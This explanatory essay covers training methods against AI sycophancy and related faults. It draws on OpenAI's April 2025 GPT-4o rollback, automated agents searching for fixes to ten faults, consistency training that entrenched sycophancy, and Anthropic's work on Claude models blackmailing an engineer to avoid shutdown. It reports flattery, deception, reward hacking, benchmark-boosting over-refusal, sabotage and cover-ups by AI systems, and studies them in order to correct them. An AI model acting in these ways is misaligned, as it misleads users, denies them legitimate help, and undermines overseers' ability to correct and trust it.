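Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false claim or praising a bad plan. A developer can't easily define its scope, because it can appear in almost any conversation and resembles some behaviors that should stay, such as politeness and sympathy. Training can also cause sycophancy by accident, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

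### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users more, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines signals such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

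To see how this could happen, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the honest answer's combined score is 0.4 higher. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer's is 0.2 higher. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiments that removed the changes one at a time.

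Before the release, the usual evaluations of ability and behavior looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used as a reward in training, so a model that won approval by flattery would do well on it. No pre-release test measured sycophancy directly. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users in the A/B test liked it.

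Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when the metrics look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the episode, also announced changes to training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Restoring the old weights discarded the update's improvements along with the fault, so the rollback doesn't show whether training could have removed only the sycophancy.

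### Ten faults, one at a time

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a paper from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that remove such faults. For each of ten faults, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with 2 to 7 billion weights, repeating four steps.

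1. An agent reads earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a method.
2. A second model checks the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or learn from a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program tests the trained model on three to five benchmarks for the fault.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

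share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, closes 25 percent of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that closes 50 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents.

| Fault | What the model does | Hidden test |
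|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback in a conversation |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request in disguise | A new kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | Tasks with software tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | New text-adventure games |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
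| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checks of summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape the text | Scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | Cases under the EU's privacy law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of pursuing the goal | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

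For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then chose one leading method per fault and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement remained. They also used an auditing tool called Petri. One model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behavior from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length.

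The size of the improvement depended on the fault and the test. The best method for reducing deception closed 82 percent of the gap on the benchmarks. In three-turn audits, however, the method chosen for deception lowered the score only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28 percent of the way to a perfect score of 1. For prompt injection, the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86 percent of the way.

Sycophancy was harder to remove. The best method closed 68 percent of the gap on a test of flattering feedback and 33 percent on a test of social sycophancy, but 26 percent overall. This implies that it closed less than 10 percent on the third test, which checks whether a model changes its answers to suit the user.

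### What the successful methods had in common

Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 74 percent used the target model's own outputs as training data. The ban on stronger teachers encouraged this, but the result also shows that a model can often generate much of the data needed to correct it. About 63 percent of the methods included a step to protect general ability, such as adding a KL penalty toward the base model or replaying ordinary examples.

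The best method for reducing deception also included near-scope examples like those in C3PO. It used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true or false. The model had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. Without the true versions, the model could have learned to contradict whatever a user added.

The researchers repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions on what the agents could try, using one run for each:

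| Methods allowed | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5 |
| The same, plus a KL term toward a frozen copy of the model | 18.7 |
| Any permitted method | 26.4 |

More freedom in choosing examples didn't help, but adding the KL term quadrupled the score. The winning method changed the activations of a copy of the model to steer it away from sycophancy, then trained the original to match the copy's answers. This is distillation with a teacher that is steered rather than prompted.

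### The capability checks

The researchers disqualified any method that caused a statistically clear drop on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval. They used only 200 or 300 questions from each benchmark, so a score usually had to fall by more than about 11 to 13 points to disqualify a method.

Smaller losses did not rule a method out. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell for all ten chosen methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for those targeting prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. The reward-hacking method also lost 10 points on GSM8K, a math test. Each IFEval drop was within its margin of error, but if scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The ten results aren't fully independent, since some share a base model, but they suggest that the methods do weaken instruction following.

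The checks cover only knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, so they wouldn't show whether a model that agrees less with mistaken users has also become colder toward distressed users.

### Optimizing a single benchmark

When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't generalize. One team, working on a single prompt-injection benchmark, closed 71 percent of the gap there. The same method widened the gap by 12 percent on a second prompt-injection benchmark and closed only 2 percent of it on a third.

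For each of three teams working on one jailbreak benchmark, the best methods improved scores on that benchmark, but the average change on three others was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

Refusing more requests also raised models' scores on a single benchmark. For the team working on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 95 percent of the gap, while methods that passed the check on harmless requests closed 43 percent. In the most extreme case, a rejected method left the model answering only 6 percent of harmless requests, when the check required 58 percent. Without that check, the search would have replaced one fault with another and recorded a higher score.

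### Consistency training

Training a model on its own outputs can strengthen a fault already present in them. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied this risk in consistency training, which teaches a model to respond similarly to related inputs. In one version, which requires no human-written answers, the model first answers a neutral question, such as what the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is. Training then makes the model more likely to give the same answer when the user adds a wrong guess of 14.

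The researchers gave 108 models a deliberate fault, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows the average change in how often the fault appeared, in percentage points, for two of these methods and for a control that trained the model on its own answers. The control used fewer models.

| Fault | Matching answers | Matching activations | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 | −7.1 |
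| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 | −0.8 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 | −0.7 |

The same training reduced two faults but increased a third, sycophancy. The increase was consistent when training matched activations, with sycophancy falling in only 10 percent of runs. When training matched answers, sycophancy fell in 35 percent of runs, so that increase could be due to chance.

In 2025, Irpan and colleagues found that consistency training reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that their results differ because the earlier study used ordinary models, whose answers to neutral questions are usually fine. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the answers used as targets were often sycophantic too. In the divisor example, though, the neutral question includes no opinion to agree with. The models may instead have learned a general style of validation and praise.

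The result also depends on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training and fell by 0.2 points in those with it.

Some of the seven methods generate several answers and train on the highest-scoring one. If half of a model's answers are sycophantic and always score higher than the others, the best of three will be sycophantic 87.5 percent of the time. But Africa and Mani found that higher-scoring answers were rarely much more likely to show a fault, so selecting answers by score can't explain most of their results. They attribute the reductions mainly to training on self-generated answers, whose distribution differs from the model's usual one. The increase in sycophancy probably has another cause, because it did not appear in the control.

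Consistency training also had the side effect of making the faulty models give more help with harmful requests. Their average score on StrongREJECT, where higher scores mean more harmful help, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

### Ten faults at once

Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite this study as a reason to correct faults together in a production model. They gave an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its alignment training. The agent could create training data but not change the training method. It optimized a Petri audit covering ten faults.

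The researchers rejected any candidate that significantly worsened one of the faults or made the model refuse more harmless requests. They also rejected candidates that made the model more likely to recognize that it was being tested, since such a model might behave well only during tests.

In about 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets and scored 65 percent on the audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had optimized its data against this same audit, so the comparison probably makes its solution look better than it is. The checkpoint had also already been trained before the agent added the 2,400 examples.

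Chen, Wen and Kirchner give more detail about two similar runs on open-weight models, with a partly different list of faults. The score multiplies the share of faults that improved by the geometric mean of the percentage of the gap closed on each of those faults. A model that closed 40 percent of the gap on five of ten faults and nothing on the other five would score 20. The table compares the best accepted version of GLM-4-32B, which scored 21.6, with the highest-scoring rejected version, which scored 48.0.

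| Fault | Accepted: gap closed (%) | Rejected: gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | 33 | 88 |
| Sexual content | 54 | 77 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 43 | 74 |
| Sycophancy and delusion | 17 | 65 |
| Self-harm | 13 | 58 |
| Deception | 23 | 49 |
| Help with dangerous activities | 9 | 43 |
| Child safety | 38 | 31 |
| Emotional reliance | 14 | 30 |
| Misinformation | 12 | 18 |

The rejected version did better on nine of the ten faults, but it refused too many harmless requests. In this run, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions did the same. On Qwen2.5-72B, 84 of 90 did, and the four highest-scoring submissions had also become worse at grade-school mathematics.

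The faults conflicted with each other much less. On GLM-4-32B, 116 of 340 submissions reduced all ten faults, and the check that no fault had become significantly worse rejected only two. In these runs, the main side effect of removing faults was therefore lost helpfulness. Even the accepted version refused slightly more often than the original model, and it only just passed the check.

### Examples of good conduct and reasons for it

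The agents' searches varied the training method and data widely, but they didn't isolate what makes an example generalize. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a fault that Anthropic had found in its own models. When acting as agents in fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time.

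The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | 3 |
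| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | About 1 |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1 |

All the similar scenarios showed the model refusing to do wrong, so good conduct alone wasn't enough. To get the explanations, the researchers generated the answers with an added instruction in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules. They removed the instruction before training, which makes this a form of context distillation.

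The advice data differ much more from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, while in the test the model must act. This dataset was as effective as a set of scenarios like the test that was 28 times its size. It also produced the best result on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior, where training on scenarios like the test had not helped.

The change of subject doesn't fully explain the drop in misalignment. Claude had also revised each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this final revision, the misalignment rate was 19 percent, barely below the starting rate. Good explanations mattered for both kinds of data.

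Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test and almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This material wasn't about blackmail, but training on it lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Li and colleagues, whose cheese experiment appears in the first section, report that training on documents about a model's intended values before fine-tuning substantially reduced this kind of misconduct.

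### Later training and new situations

A correction made partway through training has to last through the rest of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner didn't test whether their corrections last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues ran a limited test on four versions of a smaller Claude model. The versions that started out better aligned were still better aligned after reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But that training rewarded the same kind of conduct, so the test doesn't show whether the advantage would last through long training on coding or mathematics. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

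*Interpretability team priorities update*, a December post from Anthropic (Lindsey, 2026), is more pessimistic about generalization. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The post also mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey's view is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some training data generalize better than others on a finite set of tests. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but a developer can't infer from that score how a model will behave in situations the tests don't cover.
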